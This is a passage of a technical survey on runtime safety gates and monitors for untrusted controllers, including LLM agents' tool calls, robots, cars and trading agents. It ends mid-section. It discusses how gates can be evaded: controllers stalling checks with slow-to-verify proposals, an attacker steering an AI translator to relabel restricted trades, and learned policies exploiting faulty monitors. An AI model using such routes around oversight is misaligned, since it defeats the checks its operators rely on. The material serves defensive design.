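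*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic prediction to agents in which a large language model chooses each step of a task. Experts first define a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Offline, a program counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, giving a probability of 16.85 percent. The program also adds a small count to every possible transition so that rare events do not get a probability of zero.

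At run time, the monitor determines the current abstract state and uses a model checker to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor can stop the agent, ask a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt. The monitor treats the abstract state as known rather than keeping a belief over possible states. It also can't use any history that the conditions don't record. If a rule forbids leaving the stove on unattended for more than ten minutes, but no condition records the time, the estimated risk is the same after nine minutes as after five seconds. For traffic rules with time limits, ProbGuard avoids this by adding a countdown to the state.

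Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94 percent but left more of its tasks unfinished. Warnings can't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent can ignore them.

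They also tested the monitor on simulated self-driving software that does not use a language model. The average warning times before a violation in four of the seven scenarios were:

| Rule | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Avoid collisions, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
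| Avoid collisions, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |

The monitor warned before every violation, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues count as a 100 percent detection rate. But a warning 10 ms before a violation is useless, since the check itself takes about 100 ms, a full control cycle of the driving software. The household agent's check takes less than 50 ms. Engineers could probably make both checks much faster by computing each abstract state's probability offline and storing the results in a table.

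The statistical guarantee that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe would limit the error in the predicted probability, but the driving tests used only 30 recorded runs per scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires. The model also describes only one agent's behavior. If developers replace the language model, or if warnings change how the agent acts, the old counts may no longer be accurate and they have to record new runs.

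## A new proof for every action

Stored safe sets and monitors derived from proofs rely on theorems that engineers proved before they knew which action the controller would propose. A gate can instead require a new proof for each proposed action in the current situation. The proof can use all the information available to the gate at that moment, but it must be ready before the deadline.

### Searching, checking and evaluating

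Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 43 m from the obstacle, and the controller proposes to accelerate for a tenth of a second. The gate has three ways to establish that the car will still be able to stop.

People use "verifying the action" to describe three tasks with very different running times. The gate can *search* for a proof, starting with only the equations of motion and the claim, in which case it has to find an invariant such as $v^2 \le 2bs$ and a derivation that uses it. If someone else supplies the proof, the gate only has to *check* that every line follows from earlier lines under the rules of logic. Or it can *evaluate* the stopping formula, which an offline theorem has already shown to be sufficient, by inserting 43 and 20.

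A search for a proof has no useful time limit in general. In first-order logic, which allows statements about all members of an infinite set, a program can go through every possible proof and will eventually find one if it exists, but it may run forever if none does. If a formula gave the longest time needed to find a proof of any provable statement of a given length, the program could search for that long and then conclude that there is no proof. It could then determine whether any statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do.

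In more restricted languages the search always ends, but the upper limit on its running time may be too large to be useful. A statement about 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion cases. Solvers usually avoid checking most of them, but how many they must check is hard to predict. Finkbeiner and colleagues found that the running time of the SMT solver Z3 varied greatly even between runs on the same monitor and specification.

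A checker goes through a proof once, so in simple logics its running time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. The gate can limit that time by rejecting any proof above a fixed length. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, even a short proof can take a long time to check, because a single step may require the checker to compute whether two expressions have the same value. A gate that accepts Lean proofs therefore also needs a limit on computing steps.

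The checker examines every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whatever found it. A neural network can search for the proof, or the untrusted controller can send one with each action it proposes.

### Online reachability

For a physical plant, the proof is usually a calculation of every state the plant could reach. The gate starts with all the states that fit the current measurements. It uses the world model to project this set forward under the proposed plan, with every disturbance the model allows, and checks whether the result includes any dangerous states. Unlike a simulation, this reachability analysis covers all possible paths and every moment along them. The exact set of reachable states can rarely be computed, so the program calculates a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set includes no dangerous states, the plant will not reach one under the plan.

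*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) argues that road vehicles need this calculation during operation because every traffic situation is different. The method encloses all the positions that the automated car could occupy while following a planned path, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances. It does the same for the other vehicles, allowing any behavior the model permits. The plan passes if the two sets do not overlap at any point in time. Althoff and Dolan kept the calculation fast by replacing the car's nonlinear equations with linear ones around the current set, and kept it valid by treating the error as an additional disturbance. They tested the method in drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

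#### Refining the enclosure until time runs out

The length of the time steps determines how closely an enclosure fits. Suppose a car drives a quarter circle with a radius of 10 m. A single box around the whole path covers 100 m². If the program splits the path in half and encloses each part separately, the boxes cover 41 m², and with four parts they cover 20 m². A post 5 m from the path, on the inside of the bend, can lie within the single box but outside both boxes of the two-part split.

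*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that fits reachability analysis into a deadline. The program first calculates a rough enclosure with long time steps. If time remains, it halves the steps and starts again, which takes about twice as long. Every completed round encloses all the reachable states, so any round that shows no overlap with the unsafe states is a valid proof. Stopping early makes the gate more conservative but not unsafe. The program also avoids recursion and allocates no memory while it runs, so it suits small embedded processors. In the original design, a Lyapunov function described the states in which the fallback is safe, so a finite calculation could guarantee safety for all time.

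#### A model car with 25 milliseconds per check

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used this method as the gate for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car made a decision every 50 ms. The gate had 25 ms of that time to enclose the car's path over the next second and compare it with the walls, the obstacles and the predicted paths of the other cars. The first round used 10 boxes and each later round used twice as many as the one before, so a fifth round used 160. The program started another round only if it estimated that there was enough time left to finish it.

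Musau and colleagues timed the check on a laptop in simulation and on the real car's computer, a Jetson TX2. The results at 1 m/s, from 30 one-minute runs in each case, were:

| Computer | Time allowed | Mean time | Longest time in a run, on average | Checks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
| Laptop | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
| Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
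| Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

At 20 checks a second, an overrun rate of 2.83 percent means one overrun about every 1.8 seconds. The overruns happened because the estimate was sometimes wrong and because an unfinished round is useless. Both computers also ran ordinary Linux, which gives no timing guarantees, and Musau and colleagues do not claim to know the worst-case execution time.

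The Jetson appears faster mainly because it rejected more actions. The program ends a round as soon as it finds an overlap, and the real track was so narrow that it often found one. The laptop's times are therefore a better guide to how long it takes to confirm that an action is safe.

The gate assumed that the car would hold the proposed speed and steering angle for the whole second. This test is sufficient for a stationary obstacle straight ahead. Below 1.5 m/s the car could stop within about a second, and steady braking would take it only half as far as holding its speed, so a car that could hold its speed for a second without a collision has room to stop. The test is too strict in a bend, because the car will correct its steering long before the second is over. It can also be too lenient if another car changes direction, because it assumes that other cars will keep going as they were.

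In simulation, the gate eliminated all collisions for a simple path-following controller, which without the gate had crashed in every run of several tests with obstacles. It helped much less with a neural network that steered from camera images. In the hardest test with the smaller number of cars, at 1.5 m/s with obstacles, the network's collision rate fell only from 100 to 80 percent. With the same number of cars at 0.5 m/s, a third controller, which steers towards the largest gap, had no collisions without the gate and collided in every run with it. There were only five runs per test, but this result is a warning that a correct reachability calculation cannot make up for an unsafe fallback. Nobody had verified the fallback that Musau and colleagues used, and its top speed was 0.3 m/s, while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s.

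Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by looking much further ahead, but the fallback was then in control for much more of the time. Uncertainty about the car had a similar effect. The share of time for which the gate left the neural network in control was:

| Uncertainty in the model's parameters | Exact position known | Position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
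| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Each box is the starting point for the next, so any extra width keeps growing. When the car's position was estimated, the total area of the boxes grew from about 10 to more than 2,400 as the parameter uncertainty rose from 0 to 45 percent. More computing time would not have helped much, because the large boxes reflected real uncertainty about where the car could go.

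### Proofs that arrive with the code or the request

Software gates can often leave the search for a proof to someone else. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) assigns it to whoever supplies the program. The owner of a computer publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read. When untrusted code arrives, a small trusted program derives from it a logical condition that, if true, guarantees the code obeys the rules. For a loop that adds up an array of $n$ numbers, part of the condition is that every position the loop reads lies between 0 and $n-1$. The supplier must send a proof of the condition, which the computer checks when it loads the code.

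From then on, the code runs at full speed with no further safety checks. One proof covers every later run, so the check can be fairly slow. If the check takes 10 ms and the code then runs a million times, it adds an average of 10 ns per run. The supplier cannot cheat by altering the code after writing the proof, because the computer derives the condition to be proved from the code it received. If the proof still fits the altered code, that code is safe too.

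*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applies the same idea to access requests. Suppose an administrator has signed a statement that project leaders may read their project's files, and the personnel office has signed a statement that Alice leads the project. Alice combines the two into a proof that she may read the files and sends it with her request. In a logic rich enough to express such policies, the search for a proof may never end, but the server doesn't have to do it. Alice's computer searches for the proof, and the server checks the signatures and the proof's steps.

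A file system may handle thousands of requests a second, so even checking a proof for each one can take too long. *A Proof-Carrying File System* (Garg and Pfenning, 2010) has a verifier check a user's proof once, in advance, when there is no urgent deadline. The verifier then gives the user a signed token. Each time the user opens the file, the file system only has to check the token, which is much quicker. Some permissions depend on the date or on the state of the file, so the token also lists these conditions, and the file system tests them at every access. Otherwise the user could keep reading a file after their permission had expired.

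### Cedar

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, needs no proof at run time. A Cedar request specifies which user wants to perform which action on which object. An AI agent's tool call fits this form, with the agent as the user, the tool as the action and a file or an account as the object. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

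*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language restricted to keep this decision fast. Cedar has no general loops, so every evaluation ends. Most operations take constant time, and the few that go through a collection take time proportional to its size. Engineers can therefore bound the work for each request by limiting the amount of policy text and data.

Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, for example by referring to an attribute that does not exist, and this can be dangerous in a safety gate. Ignoring a permit policy is cautious, but if someone misspells an attribute in a forbid policy, the prohibition silently disappears. Engineers can prevent this by running Cedar's validator offline. A theorem in Lean shows that policies the validator accepts never cause a type error, as long as the requests and data have the declared form.

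*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes this proof and several others, including proofs that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy and that the order of the policies makes no difference. All of them are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, while customers use a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare the two by running both on millions of random inputs. This comparison and other random tests found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs found another four.

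The random tests also missed some bugs, including one in how the Rust program handled the operator "in". That operator determines whether a user belongs to a group, so such a bug can lead to a wrong decision about access. The theorems are certain only for the Lean model, and the evidence for the Rust program, which makes the real decisions, is partly statistical.

### Gates on agents' tool calls

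*VeriGuard* (Miculicich et al., 2025) also finishes the proof before the agent acts. Offline, a language model writes a specification and policy code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the specification. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code. Online, the gate runs the finished code on each action the agent proposes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) involves no proof. Users write rules, each with a triggering event, some conditions and a response. For example, a rule might require the system to ask the user before the agent transfers money to an unknown recipient. The paper reports that checking the rules takes milliseconds and prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that write code. Rules like these can be a good gate, but nothing shows that they are sufficient for safety.

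The Lean-Agent Protocol comes closest to a new proof for every action. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes it for financial trading. An AI system first translates a firm's written rules into Lean. When a trading agent proposes a trade, a program turns the proposal into a mathematical claim that the trade satisfies all the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a proof of the claim.

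#### What takes five microseconds

Rashie puts the time for each verification at about 5 microseconds. This figure comes from AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, an article about Cedar, not from tests of the protocol. In the article, it is the average time that the Lean model of Cedar takes to evaluate one test input. Evaluating an input means running a compiled program to decide whether to allow a request, and involves no proof. Disselkoen and colleagues give a median of 6 microseconds for the same operation.

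The time to check Cedar's proofs is also known. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, a benchmark page, compares how long different programs take to check the whole Lean development. Together with the time for Cedar's automated policy analysis, which uses an SMT solver to answer questions such as whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests, the figures are:

| Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
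| Evaluate one request in the Lean model | 5 µs on average | AWS |
| Answer a question about all possible requests with an SMT solver | 75 ms on average | Cutler and colleagues |
| Check all the proofs with the fastest checker | 9.8 s | Lean |
| Check all the proofs with Lean's official kernel | 2.45 min | Lean |
| Check all the proofs and compile the models | 185 s | AWS |

The last three rows cover thousands of lines of proofs and the libraries they use, so checking a proof about a single trade would take far less time, but the benchmark still gives a rough idea of the scale. The exported file has 15.9 million lines, each defining a small part of a statement or proof. The official kernel takes about 9 microseconds per line on average, so in 5 microseconds it could check about half a line. The fastest checker could check eight lines in that time, but even a proof of a simple inequality is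 usually longer.

Something also has to find the proof before the kernel can check it. Rashie suggests Lean's automated tactics for this, but the 5 microseconds do not include the time these tactics spend searching. If a search fails, the protocol records the action as refuted, even though the tactic may only have been too weak or run out of time. Blocking the trade is still the cautious choice, but the audit log would then contain a rule violation that nobody has proved.

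For many trading rules, a gate could decide within microseconds. A program can test whether a trade exceeds a limit with one multiplication and one comparison, and engineers can prove offline that the program implements the rule. The gate would then be an evaluator like Cedar and would not search for or check proofs while the agent waits. Rashie's figure is plausible for that design but not for the one in the paper.

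A search with an SMT solver can also be quick if designers restrict the language enough. Cutler and colleagues achieved their 75 ms by translating each policy into statements about only the users and objects it mentions, rather than about all users or all groups. They note that the more obvious translation, which uses general statements, makes the problem undecidable and causes the solver to time out or return "unknown".

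### What a proof about one action can and cannot establish

Proving each action separately makes a gate less conservative, because the proof can use facts that nobody knew offline. For example, if the sensors show that the next lane is free, a reachability check can confirm that a proposed swerve is safe. At 20 m/s, a swerve can start much later than full braking, and a 25 ms check uses only half a metre of the distance gained. The advantage disappears if the sensors are poor, as the results for the model car show.

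For software, the current context includes facts such as today's account balance or the owner of a file. These are usually inputs to a formula, so evaluating the formula accounts for them as well as a new proof would. A new proof is more useful when the proposal has a complicated structure that no fixed formula covers, such as a program the agent has just written.

#### Sequences of actions

Rashie gives the example of a rule against trades that exceed 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. Suppose an agent makes 20 trades, each worth exactly 10 percent of the capital still available. The gate can prove that every trade obeys the rule, but afterwards only 12 percent of the capital is left. Similarly, if an agent has permission to read a confidential file and to send emails, a gate that checks each action alone will not detect the agent emailing the file's contents.

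The gate needs a state that records what has already happened, such as the total traded today or whether the agent has read anything confidential. It also needs an invariant over that state, as in the car's safety proof. Even with both, the agent may be unable to finish what it has started. If an agent deletes an old database table and the gate then blocks it from creating the new one, the data are lost even though every decision followed the rules. For such tasks, the rules must describe a recoverable set, so that the gate allows the deletion only if a safe way to continue exists.

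*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's whole workflow before it runs. Each step has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it, and Lean verifies that the earlier steps provide everything each later step needs. On difficult software and reading tasks, workflows that passed this check scored 12 percent better on average than those that failed, though the scores measured performance rather than safety.

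The proof also assumes that if a step's starting conditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the step's final conditions, but not that it always will. Because the theorem does not rule out a bad result, Wang and colleagues examine records of actual runs to find the step that went wrong. They use Lean where the condition is precise enough, and other programs or another language model where it is not. Like ModelPlex's plant monitor, this part of the method detects a failure only after it has happened.

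#### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The rule about 10 percent of daily capital has at least three readings. It could limit each trade to 10 percent of the remaining capital, limit each trade to 10 percent of the capital at the start of the day, or limit the day's trades to 10 percent in total. Under the second reading, ten trades can use up all the capital, while under the third, the firm can trade at most a tenth of it in a day. Lean can prove that a trade satisfies any of these versions, but it can't determine which one the compliance officer meant.

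Rashie considers this translation the protocol's main weakness. If an attacker gets the AI translator to use a permitted action's symbol for a restricted one, the kernel will accept a valid proof and the gate will authorise the violation. The suggested defence is a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol, which the translator must follow. This makes the translation more consistent, but people still have to check that the table and the rules are right. A few short rules in Cedar are probably easier to review than a large body of generated Lean code.

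Rashie would also run the agent's tools in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. This can stop malicious code from reading other files, but it does not help against a wrongly translated rule, because a trade that the gate approves still leaves the sandbox and reaches the market.

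## What happens when a check does not finish in time

By its deadline, a check may have proved the proposed action safe, proved it unsafe, or reached no conclusion. It may reach no conclusion because the computation is too slow, a reachability check produces an enclosure too coarse to show whether the action is safe, a solver fails numerically, or the untrusted controller is stuck in a loop and proposes nothing. The actuators need a command in every case, so the gate must have a policy for undecided results.

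If the gate admits actions whose checks have not finished, the inductive safety proof no longer holds. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, so it can still stop when it is 44 m from an obstacle. After the gate admits three undecided proposals to hold speed, the car has only 38 m left. The controller can also get past such a gate by proposing actions that are slow to check.

The gate can instead rely on a faster check. This is safe if passing the faster check still guarantees safety, even though it rejects more actions. Examples are the stopping formula and the one-period margin test in the distributed design of Mehmood and colleagues. A check that looks for collisions only in the next second is also faster, but it misses later ones. The gate should run the faster check first, because the slower one may use up the whole period.

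If no sufficient check has succeeded by the deadline, the remaining policy is *default-deny*, which means the gate does not carry out the action.

### Denial is also an action

A database usually stays as it was when a gate refuses a write, but a car keeps moving when a gate refuses a steering command. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 100 m at 20 m/s and its wheels stay straight because the gate refused the command to turn, it is about 2 m off its path after one second. Sending a command of zero instead may be no better, since a drone that switches off its motors falls almost 5 m in the first second.

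Refusing a software action can also do harm. If an agent has taken money from one account and the gate blocks the payment into another, the money is missing. If a cooling system reads its target temperature from the database, blocking an update leaves the old target in place while the room heats up. Databases can prevent the first problem with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. When the gate blocks one change, the database cancels the whole group, a fallback its designers prepared in advance. Cancelling the group cannot unsend an email that the agent has already sent.

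When a check misses its deadline, default-deny is safe only if the gate has a fallback already proved safe from the system's state at that deadline, which may differ from its state when the check began. A classical Simplex gate meets this requirement with a fallback that engineers verified offline for a whole set of states. If the fallback is too complicated to verify, the gate needs another source of proof.

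### The Black-Box Simplex architecture

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the verified fallback with a stored plan. The untrusted controller proposes one command. A second controller, which may also be unverified, extends it into a sequence of commands meant to bring the plant to safety. The gate checks the whole sequence and stores it if it passes. If a later check fails or times out, the gate continues with the stored sequence.

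A sequence is *permanently safe* from state $x$ if, under every disturbance the model allows, the plant stays within its safety limits when the gate applies the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. For the car, "hold speed for one period, then brake fully" is permanently safe if the car has enough room to stop, because once stopped, it stays stopped while the brakes are on.

The gate consists of two functions. If $\bar s$ is the stored sequence and $\bar t$ the proposed one, the update function is

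$$\text{update}(x,\bar s,\bar t) = \begin{cases}\bar t & \text{if the gate accepts } \bar t,\\ \bar s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The step function takes the first command off the stored sequence and sends it to the plant:

$$\text{step}(\bar s) = (\bar s[0],\ \bar s[1{:}]).$$

Here $\bar s[1{:}]$ is the sequence without its first command. If only one command is left, the function keeps it for the next period. In each period, the untrusted controller proposes a command, the second controller extends it, the gate runs the update function and then the step function, and the plant moves.

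The safety theorem requires the gate to start with a permanently safe sequence and to accept a new sequence only if that sequence is permanently safe from the current state. The proof is by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe at the start of a period, the update function either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence. The step function then applies the first command, and by definition the remaining commands are permanently safe from whatever state the disturbance produces. The stored sequence is therefore permanently safe at the start of the next period, and the plant never leaves its safety limits.

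The proof does not depend on either controller, so it holds even if both are wrong. But a gate that rejected every sequence would also satisfy the theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result about when the untrusted controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave the plant in a state from which some permanently safe sequence exists, the second controller must always find such a sequence, and the gate must accept every permanently safe sequence. Real checks rarely meet the last condition, because reachability calculations overestimate which states the plant could reach.

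### Four periods with one timeout

Suppose the car is 48 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the period is 0.1 s, and the untrusted controller always proposes to hold speed. The second controller adds full braking from the next period on. The stored sequence is initially full braking.

| Period | Distance | Speed | Check | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.00 m | 20.0 m/s | Proved safe | Hold speed |
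| 2 | 46.00 m | 20.0 m/s | Proved safe | Hold speed |
| 3 | 44.00 m | 20.0 m/s | Timed out | Brake, as stored in period 2 |
| 4 | 42.03 m | 19.5 m/s | Proved safe | Hold speed |

The timeout slows the car by 0.5 m/s. If every later check also timed out, the car would keep braking and stop 4 m short of the obstacle.

The gate could have avoided even this small loss by storing a longer plan in period 1. From 48 m, the car can hold its speed for four periods and still stop in time, so if the gate had committed to that plan, a timeout in period 3 would have changed nothing. For such a plan, the gate must receive several of the controller's commands in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains a method called gatekeeper, which searches for the latest safe moment to switch to the fallback. The paper proves that gatekeeper leaves the untrusted controller alone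 in at least as many states as a method that always plans to switch after one period.

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) proves that a committed plan is safe for all time because it ends in a known safe set, like the one a predictive safety filter uses. In *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025), a robot also continues on its last committed trajectory when its planner finds no safe candidate.

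Kim and colleagues point out that all these methods may intervene when carrying on would have been safe, because they judge an action by whether the fallback would work afterwards. For example, a car about to take an exit just before an obstacle may no longer be able to brake in time, although the turn is safe.

### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated seven robots that start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and swap sides. Both controllers used numerical optimisation that was not guaranteed to find a good answer. The second controller's task was to make the robots leave the circle. In the eleventh period, it produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The gate rejected it, and the stored sequence separated the robots safely. In a harder test with 12 robots, the gate rejected ten proposals. All the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units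 apart, where the required minimum was 1.7.

The gate also had to allow for uncertainty. A reachability check for seven robots took about 1.5 ms on a laptop with errors in the measured positions and velocities, and about 2 ms with a disturbance in every step. The control period was 300 ms, so even a check 100 times slower would have met the deadline, but these are measured times, not worst-case bounds.

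The robots' check has a gap at the end of the plan. It requires that the straight lines the robots will continue along do not cross, and Mehmood and colleagues conclude that no collision can follow. But a robot can pass within 1 unit of another that is moving slowly away from its path without their lines crossing, which would violate the minimum distance of 1.7 units. A sound test would require each pair of robots to be at least 1.7 units apart and no longer getting closer, because at constant velocities the distance between them cannot start to shrink again once it has stopped shrinking.

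The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The second controller consisted of the small neural networks that approximate the ACAS Xu table, which Mehmood and colleagues extended from two aircraft to many. The gate accepted a plan only if the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 ft apart and ended in nearly level flight with all distances growing for several seconds. The smallest separations were:

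| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | At least 1,500 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed one. The half-foot margin shows how late the gate intervenes. Two F-16s flying head-on at the simulated 807 ft/s would close that distance in a third of a millisecond. The 1,500 ft limit is three times the official near-collision distance of 500 ft, which leaves some room for model errors, but the check itself made no allowance for them.

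The gate chose a plan every two seconds, and a real aircraft, unlike a simulated one, cannot wait for a late answer. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on one processor core. With a core for each aircraft, it would take about 1.1 seconds.

### Allowing for computing time

The safety theorem assumes that the plant's state does not change while the gate computes. In the formal model, the controllers and the check use the state at the start of the period, and the chosen command takes effect in that same state. A real car has moved by the time its new plan starts, so the gate has to predict the car's state at that time, as it does for other delays.

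Engineers can do this by having the gate check one period ahead. While the plant carries out the current command, the gate predicts every state in which the next period could begin and checks the new sequence from each one. If the check finishes in time, the new sequence replaces the rest of the stored one. Otherwise the stored sequence continues, and the induction works as before. But the car reacts to a new obstacle one period later, after travelling another 2 m.

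The step function still has a hard deadline, but its worst-case execution time is easy to bound because it only takes the next command from a list. It needs either its own processor or a higher priority than the check, so that a check that never finishes cannot delay it. The gate should write a new sequence into separate memory and then switch to it in one operation. Otherwise, a timeout halfway through copying could leave a mixture of the old and new sequences.

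Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit for each component, a default sequence in case a controller sends nothing, and separate hardware for the controllers. Jäger and colleagues object that checking command sequences online risks missed deadlines on embedded computers. If the step function always runs on time, a missed check reduces performance but not safety, though the objection is still serious for a system that has to do useful work.

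### Fail-safe trajectories for road vehicles

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes a gate for cars that checks one planning cycle ahead. An ordinary planner supplies an intended trajectory that will start at time $t_c$. The gate predicts every position that other road users could legally reach and finds the latest point on the trajectory from which the car can still avoid them all. From that point, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory* that ends with the car stopped in a safe place or following another vehicle at a safe distance.

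The gate stores the safe part of the intended trajectory together with the fail-safe trajectory only if it finishes before $t_c$. If it finds no fail-safe trajectory, or the computer fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. The gate keeps checking new intended trajectories and returns to normal driving as soon as one passes. The safety proof is by induction, like the one for Black-Box Simplex, and its base case is a stationary car.

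A stored trajectory stays valid because the prediction already covers every legal movement of the other road users. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. If another driver runs a red light, the stored trajectory may no longer be safe.

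In one of Pek's simulations, a slower vehicle cut in 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s and braked hard, which left the car 0.15 s before it had to begin an evasive manoeuvre. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report computing times below 40 ms, which would fit into that interval. In their 127 driving experiments with a BMW, the car always remained safe.

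Pek and Althoff also applied the gate to recordings of human driving in afternoon traffic near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, the gate could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64 percent. About half of these situations were in fact unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. In the other 54 or so, an intervention was unnecessary:

| Cause | Share of unnecessary interventions |
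|---|---|
| The model did not include right-of-way rules | 61.1% |
| The solver failed to find a trajectory | 25.9% |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 13% |

The solver failures left about 14 checks undecided in a drive of roughly 23 minutes. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. The gate did not control the car in these recordings, so they do not show how other drivers would have responded to the braking.

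### When timeouts repeat

A stored plan keeps the plant safe through any number of timeouts, but the plant may stop doing anything useful. In the four-period example, each timeout slows the car by 0.5 m/s, and each successful check lets it regain at most 0.2 m/s. If more than two checks in seven time out, the car gradually slows to a stop, even on an empty road.

Longer stored plans help if there is room for them. Suppose every accepted plan holds speed for five periods before braking. The car then brakes only after five timeouts in a row. If each check independently has a one-in-ten chance of timing out, this braking happens about once every three hours. Slow checks tend to occur together, for instance at a crowded crossing, so the car would probably brake more often.

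A sequence that is permanently safe in the model may not be in reality. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that aircraft could fly in separate circles while waiting for a person to intervene, but the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel. Designers therefore need a limit on how long the fallback may stay in control and a plan for what happens when that limit is reached.

The untrusted controller can also cause timeouts, deliberately or not. For example, a swerve between several close obstacles may need a much finer reachability calculation than braking. Default-deny prevents such proposals from causing an accident, but they can still keep the fallback in control. If several agents share a gate, one agent's slow proposals can use up the time the others need. The gate can prevent this by giving each agent its own time budget. With 20 agents, one processor and a period of 100 ms, each agent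 gets at most 5 ms.

Developers can reduce timeouts by penalising them during training, which should lead a learned policy to propose more actions that are quick to check. Penalising rejected proposals can train a policy to exploit a faulty monitor, but a policy can't exploit a timeout, because an action that times out never takes effect.

An *anytime* check has a usable result before it finishes, so the gate can still make a decision in some cases when time runs out. The reachability program that halves its time steps is one example, and *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) runs a version of it with a time budget that the user sets for each agent. If the gate abandons an unfinished round at the deadline and uses the last completed one, overruns like those that Musau and colleagues measured only make the result somewhat less precise. An optimisation solver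 with a limit on its steps offers the same benefit only if the gate tests the unfinished plan before using it.

### Proofs that expire

A correct proof can be out of date by the time the gate releases the action. Suppose the gate proves, when the car is 42 m from an obstacle, that the car can hold 20 m/s for one period and then brake safely. If the gate releases this plan one period late, the car is already at 40 m. It holds its speed until 38 m, then brakes fully and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

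The gate can prevent this by storing the proof's assumptions with each plan and testing them again at release. For the car, the assumptions are the starting time and the permitted ranges of distance and speed, so the test needs only a few comparisons. Pek's gate tests the time by comparing the clock with $t_c$.

The right response depends on which assumption has failed. If the check was only late, the gate discards the new plan and continues with the stored one. If the measured state lies outside the predicted range, the plant has behaved in a way the model does not allow, so the proof for the stored plan no longer holds either. The gate can then only use whichever fallback seems most likely to work.

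For software, the assumptions are often facts that another program can change. Suppose an account holds 1,000 euros and an agent proposes to pay out 800. While the gate is checking the payment, another program withdraws 500. The gate can record the account's version number, which changes with every write, and release the payment only if the number has not changed. Many databases can compare the number and make the payment in one indivisible operation, so no other program can act in between.

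In a busy account, however, the version number may change during every check, so the payment never goes through. The gate can instead test only what the proof needs, in this case that the account still holds at least 800 euros. A deposit then does not restart the check, but the withdrawal of 500 euros still blocks the payment.

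## Whether gating actions can replace verifying the learned policy

The safety proof for a gate assumes nothing about the untrusted controller. If the proof holds, engineers can use a learned policy without proving anything about it. The argument for doing so has five premises:

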